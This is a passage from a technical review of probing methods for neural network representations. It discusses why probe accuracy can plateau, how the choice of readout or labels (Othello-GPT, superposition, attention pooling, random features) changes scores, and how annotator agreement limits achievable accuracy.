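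A more precise calculation, using the distances directly instead of a few noise levels, gave 2.90 for the repeated statements and 4.11 and 4.63 for the two natural texts. After correction for scale, the values were 1.37, 1.75 and 1.87. The 95% interval for the corrected difference between the stories and the statements runs from 0.01 to 0.91, which barely excludes zero and doesn't cover variation between fine-tuning runs, since each text had only one. The experiment gives some evidence that robustness can differ when accuracy is equal, but it compares different training texts and doesn't show that a representation keeps developing during a plateau.

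### Changes that a new probe would not notice

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) probed the code model OpenCoder-1.5B over two trillion tokens of training. The task was to distinguish a Python construct from the same text in another role, such as the "for" that begins a loop from a "for" inside a comment. Median accuracy was 65.3% on the untrained network, 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens, and 99.9% at the end. The probe's median margin did not grow steadily. It rose from 13.8 at the first checkpoint to 16.5 after 84 billion tokens, then fell to 14.8.

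Wilam also measured which neurons respond to each construct. A construct's profile gives, for each of the model's 147,456 neurons, the neuron's average response to the construct minus its response to the same text in another role, in units of the neuron's usual variation. To estimate the noise, Wilam drew the prompts twice and measured the distance between the two profiles. Between the first two trained checkpoints, 1,000 steps apart, the typical profile moved by 8.6 times that distance. After about 84 billion tokens, it was still moving by 3.6 times that distance every 1,000 steps. Wilam warns that the noise estimate is too small, because both sets of prompts use the same eight basic code shapes for each construct, but this probably doesn't account for such large movement.

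So the neurons' responses kept changing while the probes stayed near 100%, but the information may not have changed. If training rotated all the vectors in a layer together, every neuron would respond differently, but a newly fitted linear probe could do as well as before. Because a new probe is fitted at each checkpoint, the scores don't show this kind of change.

Wilam's other experiment gives better evidence that something important was still developing. For 16 constructs, Wilam switched off the 5% of neurons with the strongest responses and measured how much worse the model predicted the code that follows. Compared with switching off random neurons, the median extra loss was 0.06 nats (0.09 bits) at the first checkpoint, 0.25 nats after 84 billion tokens and 0.40 nats (0.58 bits) at the end. The intervals around these medians are wide and overlap. Still, the model seems to have come to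 rely more on these neurons while the probe's accuracy had almost no room to rise.

The angle between two probes' weight vectors is another possible measure, and it doesn't change when the activations are rotated or uniformly rescaled. In the follow-up on moral knowledge, Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each of six moral categories, such as care and fairness, and averaged the cosine between their weight vectors. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The average peaked at 0.34 at step 5,000 and fell to 0.29 by step 36,000, while accuracy stayed between 96% and 98%. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the categories slowly became more distinct.

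The decline is small for such a noisy measurement. Each direction comes from only 64 sentences, and an earlier run that didn't fix the probes' random seed produced false jumps between 0.28 and 0.38. Fixing the seed makes the curve smooth, but the result then depends on a single seed. Repeating the series with several seeds would show whether the decline is real.

### When the network's own score is flat

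In some experiments, the network's performance plateaus while the probe's results keep changing. The best-known examples come from grokking, in which a network fits its training data almost perfectly while its test accuracy stays near chance, and then, much later, test accuracy suddenly rises.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz et al. (2026) split such networks into an encoder, which produces the last hidden representation, and a readout, the final linear layer. The readout is in effect a linear probe trained along with the network. Their tasks included addition modulo 113 and determining whether a string has an odd number of ones in three unknown positions. To assess the encoder separately, they projected the representations onto random subspaces of decreasing dimension and found the smallest dimension at which a linear boundary could still separate the classes at least half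 the time. A smaller dimension means more robust separation.

This number fell well before test accuracy jumped. Depending on the task and the type of network, 20% to 80% of its total fall on the training data came before the jump, as did 5% to 50% of its fall on the test data. Meanwhile, the updates to the readout favoured the training examples over the test examples. Chou and colleagues conclude that the representation improves slowly but steadily, while the readout adapts faster and fits the training examples before the representation is good enough to generalise. The low end of the test range weakens this conclusion, because in some networks nearly all the improvement on the test examples came during or after the jump.

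They also found a case where the representation got worse. An earlier experiment had produced grokking on handwritten digits with 1,000 training images and initial weights more than four times their normal size. In that setup, the accuracy of new linear probes fell and the classes became harder to separate before test accuracy rose. With normal weights and the full training set, both the decline and the delayed jump in test accuracy disappeared. The representation can therefore improve or deteriorate during a long plateau in the network's accuracy, and probing the encoder helps show which is happening.

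In the small transformers studied in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), a linear probe could also find the right answer in the activations at checkpoints where the model couldn't yet produce it. This held for all eight tasks. As the paper points out, the probe itself may have learned part of the mapping from activations to answers, so its success doesn't show that the model could use the information.

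Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *Do Mice Grok?*, looked for the same pattern in animals by reanalysing recordings from the smell-processing cortex of four mice. The mice had learned in about eight days to tell one mixture of three chemicals from hundreds of others, and then kept practising for 18 more days, performing almost perfectly. Each day's data covered about 200 trials and 15 neurons. A linear decoder fitted to each day's recordings became more accurate during the extra practice, although the mice's behaviour hardly changed.

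The responses to the target and the other smells also moved apart in three of the four mice. In one, the average correlation between the two fell from −0.04 to −0.49. In the fourth, it rose slightly, from −0.18 to −0.11. Kumar and colleagues also report that the hardest trials moved further from the decoder's boundary. But the hardest 1% of 200 daily trials is two trials, and they acknowledge that the trends can be noisy with so few neurons.

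The mouse result differs from the OLMo plateau because the decoder's accuracy was still rising in the mice. The study is therefore evidence that behaviour can be a poor guide to a representation, but it doesn't show that a representation keeps improving once a decoder's accuracy is flat.

Kumar and colleagues note that a margin can grow either because the decoder trains for longer on fixed representations or because the representations change. Only the second is evidence about the network, so they trained each day's decoder to convergence before comparing margins. Reblitz-Richardson gave every probe the same 50 passes, with no check for convergence. If probes fit faster at some checkpoints than at others, part of any change in critical noise could come from the probes.

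To find out why learning might continue after perfect performance, Kumar and colleagues trained a small network on an artificial version of the smell task. Its margin kept growing after it had classified every training example correctly, and it gradually learned to reject difficult new mixtures. They then replaced cross-entropy with a hinge loss, which is zero for any example beyond a fixed distance from the boundary. With this loss, the margin and the loss on new mixtures stopped improving at about the same time as the training loss. In this network, the late improvement depended on a loss that keeps falling as separation increases, even after every answer is right.

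## Is the information stored in a form the probe cannot read?

Researchers can keep the network fixed and change only the readout, meaning the labels, the probe family, or how they combine vectors before probing. The XOR example showed that a new readout can raise the performance ceiling in principle, and new readouts have also raised it for trained networks.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

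The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained for *Emergent World Representations*. (A different Li probed GPT-2 with prompts.) In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line. The model trained on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games, without the rules or any picture of the board. It learned to predict a legal next move with an error rate of 0.01%.

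Li and colleagues trained linear and MLP probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty from the model's 512 activations at the latest move. The linear probe's error stayed between 20.4% and 23.1% at all eight layers, while the MLP's fell from 11.3% at the first layer to 1.7% at the seventh. On an untrained copy of the network, the MLP's error never fell below 25.4%, so the MLP could not have worked out the board from the moves by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have "a simple linear form".

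In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the lowest error at any layer.

| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
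| MLP, black/white/empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The linear probe did better with the new labels than the MLP had with the old ones. A disc is black if it is black's turn and the disc is "mine", or if it is white's turn and the disc is "yours". Colour is therefore an XOR-like combination of two facts, and a linear probe can't compute it even if it can read both facts perfectly. Training one black/white probe on black's turns and another on white's turns would also have worked, because "mine" always means the same colour within each set.

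This also explains why the earlier linear probes plateaued where they did. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data are empty, and Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy partway through the first layer. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be wrong on half of the other 47%, an error rate of 23.5%. The two earlier linear probes had error rates of 20.4% and 25.0%.

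The plateau across layers was also misleading. In Nanda and colleagues' results, the linear probe's accuracy on black and white stayed between 74.4% and 75.0% from the second layer onwards. Over the same layers, its accuracy on "mine" and "yours" rose from 94.8% to 99.6%. The network was still computing the state of the board in these layers, but a linear probe could not detect this using the black and white labels.

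Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the network uses these directions. They added one of the linear probe's directions to the activations to switch a disc from "yours" to "mine", and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10. Editing the activations with the MLP probe, a slower method from the earlier paper, reduced it to 0.12. Both probes had therefore found something that affects the network's output, and the test doesn't favour either description.

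Nanda and colleagues' control with an untrained network is weak. Their linear probe scored at most 37% on it, while always guessing each square's most likely state would score 61.8%. The probe probably failed to fit, so its score doesn't show how well a linear probe could read "mine" and "yours" from an untrained network. The board result doesn't seem limited to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that the models learned similar board features.

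### A pendulum in two dimensions and in eight

Nanda and colleagues had to guess which labels would suit the network, but in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026) chose a system with a known state. This was a rigid pendulum, whose motion depends only on its angle and angular velocity. They trained a network on up to 1,000 one-second videos without giving it either quantity. The network compressed two successive frames into a few numbers, called the bottleneck, and learned to make these numbers predict the next ones.

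Martini and colleagues then froze the network and compared two kinds of probe. The first expands the bottleneck into hundreds of fixed random non-linear features and trains only a linear readout. The second is an MLP with all its layers trained. They trained the network ten times at each bottleneck size. The table gives the angle error in degrees for the best of the ten runs and for the average run.

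| Probe | Two dimensions, best | Two dimensions, mean | Eight dimensions, best | Eight dimensions, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 random features | 1.62 | 15.79 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 2,048 random features | 1.31 | 15.71 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| MLP, one layer of 32 units | 1.81 | 15.85 | 0.73 | 1.58 |
| MLP, two layers of 128 units | 0.28 | 13.49 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| MLP, three layers of 1,024 units | 0.23 | 13.44 | 0.17 | 0.21 |

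With two dimensions, the MLP with 128 units per layer cut the best error from 1.62° to 0.28°. The largest MLP had more than 120 times as many weights but lowered the error only to 0.23°. Martini and colleagues conclude that the angle was stored in a curved form that a modest non-linear probe could read.

The gain is clear only in the best runs. The mean errors differ by about 2°, while the standard deviation between runs is about 15°. Some of the ten networks evidently learned a poor representation, and even an MLP with two million weights couldn't recover the angle well from those. The apparent plateau in mean error as probe size increases is therefore more likely due to the networks than to the probes.

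With eight dimensions, the random-feature probes did as well as the best MLPs. Two estimates of how many dimensions the vectors actually occupied were still about two, so the network wasn't storing any new quantities. The extra dimensions let it store the same two quantities in a form that was easier to read, and also made the ten runs much more alike. The smallest MLP still did worse than 512 random features, probably because it was too small or poorly trained.

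The comparison leaves out the ordinary linear probe, since neither probe is linear in the bottleneck's coordinates. A linear probe would struggle to recover angular velocity from a two-dimensional bottleneck, because velocity corresponds roughly to distance from the centre of the learned map, and no weighted sum of two coordinates gives a distance.

### More features than dimensions

A language model may need to store far more features than its activation vector has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions of all the features present in the input. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, so reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

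*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes storing features linearly from being able to read them linearly, which researchers often treat as the same thing. A layer stores features linearly if its activation vector f equals z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where zᵢ is the value of feature i and aᵢ is its direction. Feature i is linearly readable if some probe vector b gives b·f close to zᵢ for every input.

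A linear probe can fail to read a feature even when the representation stores it linearly. Suppose three features, each either present or absent, have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), and the representation is the sum of the directions of those present. If only the third is present, the vector is (0.7, 0.7), which lies on the straight line between (0, 0), where no feature is present, and (1, 1), where only the first two are. A linear probe's score at a point between two others on a line lies between their scores. So any linear probe that correctly reports the third feature as absent at both ends will wrongly report it as absent at (0.7, 0.7). All eight combinations of features give different vectors, though, so a non-linear decoder can identify every one.

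Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions d a layer needs to store m features when at most k are present at once. A linear probe for feature i returns

Σⱼ zⱼ (bᵢ·aⱼ),

which should equal zᵢ to within an error ε. If bᵢ·aᵢ is 1 and each of the other products is below ε/k, the interference adds up to less than ε. Random directions in d dimensions overlap by at most roughly √(log m / d), so a number of dimensions proportional to k² log m is enough. Garg and colleagues also prove that no cleverer choice of directions and probes does much better, since any choice needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions. Non-linear decoding needs only about k log(m/k).

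Doubling the number of features present at once therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for non-linear decoding and nearly quadruples the number needed for linear probes. The lower bound for linear probes also applies when the features are binary and the probe only has to classify them, so adding a constant and a final non-linear function, as logistic regression does, doesn't help much.

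These bounds require the probes to work for every possible combination of k features. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that far fewer dimensions are needed if the probes only have to work with high probability on any given combination. If the directions are random, the interference from k features is partly positive and partly negative, so it grows like √k instead of k, and about k log m dimensions are enough.

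The difference is large at realistic sizes. With 10,000 features, 10 present at once, an allowed error of 0.5 and no noise, Vompa's formula gives about 1,160 dimensions for a 99% chance of reading a given combination correctly. A similar calculation gives about 18,400 for keeping every overlap below ε/k, which protects all combinations. Many language models have a few thousand activations per layer, which is between the two figures. Neither figure is a minimum, but this suggests that linear probes could work on most inputs and still fail on some combinations.

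Superposition therefore explains errors on unusual inputs better than it explains a low score across all inputs. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", where a familiar feature appears without the features that usually accompany it. In trained networks, features that often occur together may have similar directions, so their interference could add up instead of cancelling. The random-direction estimate would then underestimate the interference.

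An MLP probe that does no better than a linear one doesn't rule out superposition. The classical decoders are given every feature's direction in advance, whereas an MLP probe has only the labels for one property to learn from. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative non-linear decoders, so a language model may decode features better than either probe and could use some that a linear probe on the same layer can't read.

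### What an average discards

Researchers often average the vectors of all the tokens or image patches before training a probe. If changing one object affects M of an image's N patches, the average moves by only M/N times the average change in those patches. For an object that affects 4 of 576 patches, that is 1/144 of the change. Larger probe weights could compensate, but they would also amplify the variation that every other object in the image adds to the average.

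In *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026) measured the effect with SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. Their synthetic images contained a small target and 10 to 50 other objects, and the probe had to identify which of six colour and shape combinations the target had. They trained the probe on 6,000 images and tested it on pairs, each made up of an image and an edited copy with a different answer. A pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both images. Guessing would succeed on 2.8% of pairs.

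They compared the average with an attention-based probe, which learns a query vector q. The probe gives each patch vector xᵢ a score proportional to q·xᵢ (after normalising xᵢ), turns the scores into weights αᵢ that add up to one, and passes Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ to the classifier. The labels don't include the target's location, so the probe has to learn from the task alone which patches matter. As an upper reference point, they also averaged only the patches that overlap the target.

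A second task used photographs. Each pair of questions was about the colours of two objects of the same kind, such as the animal above and the animal below. Here the attention probe calculated its query from the question.

| Readout | Synthetic images, pairs correct | Photographs, pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all patches, or SigLIP's summary vector | at most 3.5% | about 4% |
| Attention probe | 93.5% | 17% |
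| Average of the target's patches | 99.3% | 33% |
| No image information | 2.8% | 2.3% |

On the synthetic images, changing the readout raised the score by 90 points with the network frozen. Every readout fed the same kind of one-hidden-layer MLP, so a non-linear classifier had not been enough to recover the information after averaging. A tie between linear and MLP probes on an averaged vector is therefore weak evidence about what the separate token vectors contain.

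Michalkiewicz and colleagues also compared how much each readout changed when an irrelevant object changed and when the target changed. For the average and the summary vector, changing an irrelevant object had 7 to 15 times as large an effect as changing the target. For the attention probe, the ratio was about 0.3. Both global readouts were nearly perfect when the target appeared alone, which fits the explanation that other objects were obscuring the target's signal.

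On the photographs, the attention probe was right on four times as many pairs as the average, but even a probe given the correct region failed on two thirds of them. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from something other than finding the region, such as the patch vectors, the classifier's training or the colour labels.

Attention-based probing is now an established alternative for image models. *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) reports it alongside ordinary linear probing, and *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) tests pooling methods from a range of vision models. But averaging isn't always the worse choice. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) probed the image model DINOv3 for the positions of people and animals in drawings.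 Averaged patches gave a higher R² than the summary token for the animals (0.91 against 0.87), but a lower one for the larger figures of people (0.77 against 0.89).

Reblitz-Richardson's 77% plateau also came from averaged activations. The sentences are short, so one word has far more weight in the average than a small object has in an average over an image. Still, an attention probe on the separate tokens could easily test whether averaging lowers the score.

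### When random features are enough

The pendulum study put a layer of random features in the probe. If the network itself contains such a layer, a linear probe may score highly even though training did not organise the representation. Kutluozen and colleagues prove a general version of this claim.

Suppose that the quantity to predict, z(x), can be written as an average over infinitely many random features ψ of the input, each multiplied by some coefficient β. A representation with d of these features, drawn at random, gives a sample from that average. A linear probe with weights proportional to the coefficients β computes the sample mean, and its expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. Here K is the largest size of any feature, and R² limits the mean square of the coefficients, so it is larger for quantities that are harder to build from these features. For k such quantities, the expected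 total error is at most kK²R²/d. By Markov's inequality, the error is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ kK²R²/(εδ).

The proof shows that a good linear probe exists, but a researcher with few labels might not find it. The proof also does not cover quantities too irregular to be written as such an average.

To see how wide a network has to be in practice, Kutluozen and colleagues simulated inputs that depend non-linearly on two hidden numbers. They passed these inputs through a small network and probed its output for the two numbers. With random weights, the linear probe's R² was already close to 1 at a width of about 100, so a trained network of that width did no better.

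They therefore also used linear regression to predict the activations from the hidden numbers. The R² of this reverse prediction is the share of the activations' variance that the numbers explain. Suppose a representation has 100 activations of equal variance, of which two are the hidden numbers and 98 are unrelated to them. A linear probe reads both numbers perfectly, but the reverse R² is only 0.02.

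| Network with 1,024 activations | Linear probe R² | Reverse R² |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 |
| Trained to report the numbers | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with a penalty on large weights | 1.00 | 0.99 |

All three networks have perfect probe scores, but the two numbers dominate the activations in only one of them. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that the penalty causes this difference because reading a number from a low-variance direction requires large readout weights.

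They probed DINOv3 for 12 positions in drawn scenes. When they chose the linear probe's penalty by cross-validation, its R² was 0.91 on the trained network and 0.66 on an untrained one. With a fixed penalty, R² on the untrained network was only 0.33. The untrained network's activations vary much less than the trained network's, so a linear probe needs larger weights to read them. The fixed penalty held those weights down, which halved the R².

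The reverse R² separated the two networks more clearly, at 0.19 for the trained one and 0.02 for the untrained one. A low value is partly unavoidable, because 12 quantities can explain at most the variance along the 12 directions in which the activations vary most. The trained network reached 31% of that maximum and the untrained one 4%. Kutluozen and colleagues place DINOv3 between a random feature map and a representation organised mainly around the positions.

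The reverse test can also mislead, as Kutluozen and colleagues' control on raw pixels shows. A linear probe on the same scenes, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, reached an R² of 0.995, higher than on DINOv3. The pixels' reverse R² was 42% of its maximum, compared with 31% for DINOv3. On dSprites, a set of simple shapes, the untrained DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.61 and the trained one 0.09, although the linear probe did better on the trained network. An untrained network that changes its input very little can do well on the reverse test when the probed quantities account for most of the variation in the pictures. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore treat a low reverse score as evidence against a representation organised around the probed quantities, but don't treat a high score as proof of one.

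Untrained networks also do well outside these test sets. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (Wheeler, Kuchera and colleagues, 2026) probed networks that process recordings of particle tracks. A network with random weights was highly informative on several classification tasks, as the untrained layers above ELMo's word vectors were for parts of speech.

A linear probe at its maximum score shows that the information is present and easy to read, but doesn't show whether training put it in that form. Testing the same probe on an untrained network and on the raw input can help answer that. The score also doesn't measure how much of the representation is devoted to the property. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model that Kutluozen and colleagues tested, the probe's R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while the reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

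A high score also does not guarantee that the probe will work on different inputs. Kutluozen and colleagues drew the same kinds of scene in an underwater style and a Western style, then trained probes in one style and tested them in the other. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles for the trained network, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. Training made the probes' directions transfer better between styles, but not fully.

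## Do the labels and the metric allow a higher score?

A better readout can't help a probe that already scores as high as its labels allow. If a random 10% of the test labels are wrong, a probe that knows every true answer scores only 90%. For a two-way label, suppose that a probe is truly right on a share a of the items, and that a share e of the labels are wrong, independently of the probe's own mistakes. Its measured accuracy is then

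a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

The second term counts the items where the probe and the label are both wrong and therefore match. With 10% wrong labels, a measured score of 82% corresponds to a true accuracy of 90%.

Wrong labels in the training set usually lower a probe's score less than wrong test labels do, because random errors partly cancel out over many examples. Better training can't remove the limit that wrong test labels put on the score. This limit belongs to the label-uncertainty part of the probe's loss, and researchers often estimate it from how often human annotators agree.

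### Probes at 60% and annotators at 63%

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) probed language models for human preferences. In HH-RLHF, one of the datasets they used, crowdworkers talked to a language model and chose between two replies at each turn. They trained a linear probe, usually on 500 such pairs, to classify each reply as chosen or rejected. In testing, the probe was right about a pair if it scored the chosen reply higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

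| Pretrained model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2% | 62.6% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61.5% | 60.2% | 79.0% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 57.7% | 62.1% | 75.3% |

Galatolo and Beloucif cite an agreement rate of about 63% for HH-RLHF. They suggest that the probe is approaching "the fundamental noise floor of human preference annotation", and that neither the model nor the probe is limiting the score.

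Researchers often assume that the rate at which annotators agree is the highest accuracy a system can reach. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of this assumption and found six papers that assert it without citing a source. They also found 20 systems that had scored higher than the annotators' agreement. Some of those comparisons may be uneven, because researchers often compare a system's F1 score with kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance.

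### What 63% agreement allows

Suppose that the annotators are interchangeable, so that each label is an independent draw from the same population. For a given item, let ½ + d be the share of annotators who prefer the more popular option. Then d is 0 if they are evenly split and ½ if they are unanimous. The best prediction of one annotator's label is the popular option, which is right with probability ½ + d. Two annotators agree if both choose the popular option or both choose the other one, which has probability

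(½ + d)² + (½ − d)² = ½ + 2d².

If agreement averages 63% over all items, the average of d² is 0.065. The best possible accuracy is ½ plus the average of d, which can take a range of values for the same average of d².

Since d is never more than ½, d² is never more than d/2. The average of d is therefore at least twice the average of d², or 2 × 0.065 = 0.13, so the best accuracy is at least 63%. It is exactly 63% if annotators are unanimous on 26% of the items and evenly split on the other 74%.

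The average of d² is never less than the square of the average of d, so the average of d is at most √0.065, or 0.255. The best accuracy is therefore at most 75.5%, which it reaches if the annotators split 75.5 to 24.5 on every item.

Under these assumptions, the agreement rate is the lowest possible ceiling. A probe can score above it by choosing the popular option every time, whereas two annotators' choices each vary randomly. A probe at 61.5% could be 1.5 or 14 points below the ceiling.

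In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. They simulated annotators who label a number x as positive with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Two annotators had an average kappa of 0.16 with each other, while a logistic regression trained on 1,000 of their noisy labels had a kappa of about 0.35 with them. With two equally common classes, these kappas correspond to 58% and 67.5% raw agreement, and the derivation gives a ceiling between 58% and 70%. When the model was denied a variable that the annotators used, its agreement with them could fall below their agreement with each other. The same can happen to a probe if the network has discarded information that the annotators used.

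Human annotators also disagree about labels. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) asked two people and a language model to sort 120 pieces of model reasoning into five categories. The two people agreed with each other 38.3% of the time, while one agreed with the language model 55.0% of the time and the other 65.8%.

### Who agreed with whom

The 63% figure comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It is the average agreement between crowdworkers and researchers at Anthropic, the AI company that created HH-RLHF, on about 320 test-set comparisons. With so few comparisons, sampling error alone is about 5 points either way. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends reporting confidence intervals with agreement figures for reasons like this.

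More importantly, the researchers and the crowdworkers weren't interchangeable. The probe has to predict a crowdworker's choice, so the derivation requires the agreement rate between two crowdworkers. The lower end still holds, because a researcher who reads the same conversation predicts the crowdworker's choice with 63% accuracy. But the upper end doesn't hold, because the two groups may have applied different standards. If all crowdworkers applied one standard consistently and the researchers applied another, the groups could agree 63% of the time while a perfect predictor of the crowdworkers scored 100%.

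The sample was also unusually hard. Bai and colleagues' preference models, which are whole networks fine-tuned to predict the crowdworkers' choices, scored several points lower on the 320 comparisons than on the full test set. One preference model scored 74%, 70% and 67% on three test sets with replies from successively better assistants, so the labels in all three allow a score above 63%. The lowest of these scores is 5.5 points above Galatolo and Beloucif's best pretrained probe. If their test pairs are similar, label noise can't explain that gap.

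The preference model learned from a collection of about 160,000 comparisons, so its success doesn't show that Llama 3.2 3B's activations hold the same information. The limit could still be the network, the probe, or the probe's 500 training pairs. Those pairs give only 1,000 vectors of 3,072 activations each, so the probe could overfit. Galatolo and Beloucif report that performance levels off after about 500 pairs, but they measured how often a language model trained on the probe's labels beat or tied with a baseline, so the probe's own accuracy could have kept rising.

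For Qwen 3 0.6B, a classifier fine-tuned on the same 500 pairs as the probe scored 85.5% on Nectar, ten points above the probe. On HH-RLHF, the classifier scored 56.5%, slightly below the probe's 57.7%. The HH-RLHF result is weak evidence that the labels limit the score, because the small training set could also have held both methods back. The probe may also be limited because it learned to judge replies one at a time, although "chosen" describes a comparison. Training it on the difference between the two replies' vectors would remove whatever the shared prompt adds to both.

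A few prolific annotators can raise the ceiling further. Early in the project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the HH-RLHF data, and each wrote the user's side of the conversation and chose the replies. A predictor that recognises a worker's writing style could learn that worker's preferences. The ceiling would then depend on how often people agree with themselves. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) found that people agreed with themselves more often than with each other in all but one of its datasets. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes models that exceeded the usual agreement between experts on brain recordings, and explains that a single team had labelled the data.

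### When accuracy hides an improvement

The choice of metric can also make a probe's score look flat. Mendi and Bent's main task is to decide whether an assistant should speak at a given moment in a group conversation. It should speak at only about 13% of moments, so a probe that always predicts silence is about 87% accurate. Mendi and Bent warn that accuracy can hide information in such cases and rely mainly on AUC, which depends only on how the probe ranks the examples.

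They don't report a probe's accuracy and AUC side by side, but an invented example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose 130 out of 1,000 moments call for speaking. Probe A gives every moment a 13% chance of calling for speaking. Probe B gives a 40% chance to 200 moments, 80 of which call for speaking, and a 6.25% chance to the other 800, which include the remaining 50.

| Metric | Probe A | Probe B |
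|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87% | 87% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Log loss | 0.56 bits | 0.46 bits |

Neither probe ever gives a chance above 50%, so both always predict silence. A researcher who tracked only accuracy while A gradually turned into B would see no change.

A macro-F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of the two classes, can also fall when a model's ranking is about as good as before. Mendi and Bent fine-tuned a language model on data in which half of the moments called for speaking, then tested it at the natural rate of 13%. Fine-tuning lowered its macro-F1 from 0.536 to 0.357 but hardly changed its AUC, which went from 0.637 to 0.66. The model ranked the moments about as well as before but spoke too often. A logistic probe trained on balanced data would have the same problem, and subtracting ln(0.87/0.13), or about 1.9, from its logit would correct for the difference in class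 frequencies.

Log loss (the cross-entropy that probes train on) can distinguish two probes with equal accuracy because it depends on the probabilities they assign. If both probes use the same representation, any difference in their expected loss comes from the probes. But log loss penalises overconfidence. A probe that is right 80% of the time has a loss of 0.72 bits if its confidence is always 80% and 1.34 bits if its confidence is always 99%. Rescaling the scores on development data can correct the overconfidence without changing their ranking, and researchers should do this before they interpret a high loss as a sign that the representation lacks information.

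For interchangeable annotators, agreement also constrains the lowest possible log loss more tightly than the highest possible accuracy. The lowest expected loss on each item is the entropy of the annotators' choices. Plotted against the item's agreement rate, this entropy is a concave curve that falls from 1 bit at 50% agreement to 0 at 100%. Its average over items with 63% mean agreement therefore lies between 0.74 bits, on the straight line joining those endpoints, and 0.80 bits, on the curve itself. A well-calibrated probe with a loss of 0.95 bits would clearly be above the minimum, although its accuracy alone might not show whether a higher score is possible.

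### Measuring the label ceiling

The most direct way to estimate the highest score the labels allow is to collect several labels for each item. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimate the lowest possible error for a binary label by averaging the smaller of p and 1 − p over the items, where p is the probability of a positive label. The estimate is unbiased if the researcher knows p for each item. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, warn that inaccurate probabilities can make the estimated error unreasonably high.

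Estimating the error from only a few votes per item gives a figure that is too low. With three annotators, the minority's share of the votes is one third if they disagree and zero otherwise, so it averages p(1 − p). At 63% agreement, that average is 18.5%, which puts the estimated ceiling at 81.5%, above the true maximum of 75.5%. Three votes per item also can't distinguish the two extreme cases in the derivation, since annotators are unanimous on 44.5% of items in both. A fourth vote helps because two-against-two splits occur on 28% of items if the disagreement is concentrated and on 21% if it is evenly spread.

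*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) shows that estimates of the lowest possible error depend heavily on the method used. It uses GoEmotions, a collection of online comments with about 3.4 annotators each. A classifier had an error of 38.8% on seven emotion categories. Raw vote shares put the lowest possible error at 25.8%, while a method that corrects for small samples put it at 39.1%. Across all the methods, the estimated unavoidable share of the classifier's error ranged from 0.38 to 1.03, although a share above 1 is impossible. Inoshita firmly concludes only that at least about a third of the error is unavoidable.

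These estimates also depend on what counts as an error. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues that disagreement between annotators often reflects real differences in judgement or several plausible answers. More careful annotation can remove mistakes, but these differences will still limit the score if the probe has to predict one person's choice.

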